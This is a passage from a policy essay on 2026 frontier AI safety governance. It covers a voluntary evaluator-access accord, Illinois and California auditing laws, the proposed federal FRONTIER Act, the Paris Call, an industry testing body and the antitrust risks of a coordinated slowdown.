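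Still, a deadline makes a promise much easier to check. From 1 January, anyone can ask each company whom it has hired. OpenAI may answer that it had already complied, because it presented its November agreements with four assessors as supporting the accord. The deadline could matter more for companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders had not matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. The joint commitments made at Seoul in 2024 led slower companies that signed them to publish safety frameworks.

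Congress probably wouldn't have passed a law that autumn even if the companies had refused to sign the accord. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose and on which Congress was already deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force and that consensus was "elusive". The accord mainly made the absence of a law easier to defend. As the model predicts, the companies didn't have to offer much when a law was already unlikely.

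### The states legislate anyway

States still passed AI laws after the June order. In July, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a law that requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). On 9 September, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside evaluation.

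The first, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The second, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Once it takes effect, auditors must register before carrying out a "covered" audit in California, meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

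California originally gave itself until January 2028 to write the criteria for verification organisations and until January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to publish the criteria by 1 May 2027 and open the registry the same year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

Unlike the Illinois law, neither California law requires companies to be audited. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the law as a "voluntary flexible framework". A company that wants an assessment chooses a verification organisation and may pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

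CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's drafts and final text, shows how close California came to giving auditors a very different role. In an early version, a developer whose model had a certificate from a private body could use the certificate as a defence if the model injured someone. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit.

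Under the final law, a court can examine how good an audit was. This was an important improvement over letting an auditor's certificate protect a company from lawsuits. That protection would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and a lenient auditor could have charged a lot for its approval.

Under AB 1405, the auditor must report the results to the company, suggest remedies for any faults, describe any important gaps in its own access, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit. OpenAI's November agreements had no general check on whether OpenAI followed its own safety standards. But the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no duty to publish the auditor's report or repair the faults.

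A bad finding could still have consequences. Auditors have to keep their records for at least 10 years, so if a model later harmed somebody, a report of faults the company had ignored might become evidence against it. That risk gives companies a reason to fix the faults, but also gives those worried about what an audit would find a reason not to order one.

The law deals with some of the conflicts of interest that critics have found among AI evaluators. An auditor may not check its own work, or take on an audit if another business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, so if its work at Anthropic counted as a covered audit, that business would have to pass this test. An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the past year, played an important role at the company in the matter being audited.

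The rule on future jobs is weaker. An earlier draft barred auditors from accepting a job at a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars the individuals doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company as soon as they finish.

The software industry was divided over these laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both, but announced this on the day Newsom signed them, too late to help them pass the legislature.

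Company promises don't seem to have been the main source of SB 813 either. McNerney's office credits the idea to an expert panel that Newsom had convened. Newsom's order of 18 September is better evidence that promises can influence governments. Six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Newsom asked national experts to advise on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. He also asked about independent checks on the companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The summer's hacking incidents surely mattered too, but Amodei had made it difficult for companies to argue that embedding evaluators was impossible.

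### A federal bill and a declaration in Paris

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would make a version of the September pledges compulsory. It would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The bill would rely on independent verification organisations, as California does, so a company would presumably choose from those that qualified.

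Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill could give a bad finding much greater consequences than the accord or the Californian laws do. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But it would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator and a company might argue about what counts as dangerous. It also would not override stronger state laws. Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 December 2026.

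International promises have been even softer. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate", which the Frontier Model Forum also uses, lets a company decide whether to admit an evaluator and which one. The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a bad finding would not automatically stop anything. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

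### An industry standards body

Companies could instead set up a common body to write the tests, so that none of them could choose its own. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body of this kind, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, writes that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks and that they began before that month's public arguments about slowing down.

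FINRA is private, but it has powers that a purely voluntary AI standards body would lack. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a test result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she listed include a requirement to fix the faults that evaluators find.

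With a common body, a few companies would also choose the tests together instead of each choosing its own. That would make it harder for any one company to pick favorable tests, but the group might agree on tests that all its members expect to pass, or that smaller rivals can't afford. California's SB 813 offers a better model, in which state officials write the criteria and must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

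### The antitrust problem

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on safety measures, especially measures that limit what they sell. A good motive is not always a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Agreeing on how to test a model is much safer legally than agreeing on how quickly to build one.

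Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety standards and the pace of development. Altman's view is that safety work needn't wait for a waiver. He is right about evaluators, because a company can let them in without consulting anyone. His view is less convincing for a joint slowdown, which requires an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers may struggle to show that the companies agreed on anything, since a chief executive can praise an idea in public without making a deal with a rival. But company lawyers now have a reason to advise against even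 talking about a slowdown.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which would help companies predict what the government will prosecute. However, guidance generally wouldn't stop private customers from suing, as they did in the September case.

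A law would largely avoid the difficulty. If Congress required every frontier company to pass the same test before releasing a model, the companies would be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement with each other. The difficulty limits what promises can do in the United States, because the promises that would slow the race most are also the riskiest for companies to make to each other.

### Do companies follow each other in backing laws?

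OpenAI matched Anthropic's access pledge within a day, but companies' support for laws hasn't followed this pattern. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, a month after OpenAI raised the idea of recognising other frameworks instead. A year later, OpenAI backed SB 813 and AB 1405 and called for mandatory national rules. This was three days before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a reply. OpenAI also endorsed two other Californian bills that day, on children's use of companion chatbots and on screening for biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

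OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act fits the idea that promises make laws easier to support. Politico reported that support on 15 September, three days after Altman promised to admit evaluators. After that promise, OpenAI would lose little from a law that required the same of every company, and it would gain because the law would also bind Google and Meta. But the promise may have made little difference, because OpenAI had already called for national rules on 9 September, when Lehane wrote that it would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. OpenAI's support will mean more if the company still backs a version of the bill that demands wider access than it gave its assessors in November.

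Companies have less reason to match a rival's support for a law than a rival's pledge, because silence after a pledge can look suspicious. If Anthropic endorses a bill and it passes, the bill binds OpenAI whether or not OpenAI endorsed it. A company can also stay silent in public while its trade association opposes the bill.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that promises delay laws mainly where politicians already want to avoid them. Trump opposed new AI rules before the accord, and the accord gave him something to offer instead. Illinois and California legislated despite years of voluntary commitments, and California had earlier drawn on those commitments in writing a law. If a company has no auditor by the 31 December deadline and faces no consequences, supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have a good example. If all six companies have hired one, opponents could argue that no law was necessary,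 even though the auditors may not yet have examined anything.
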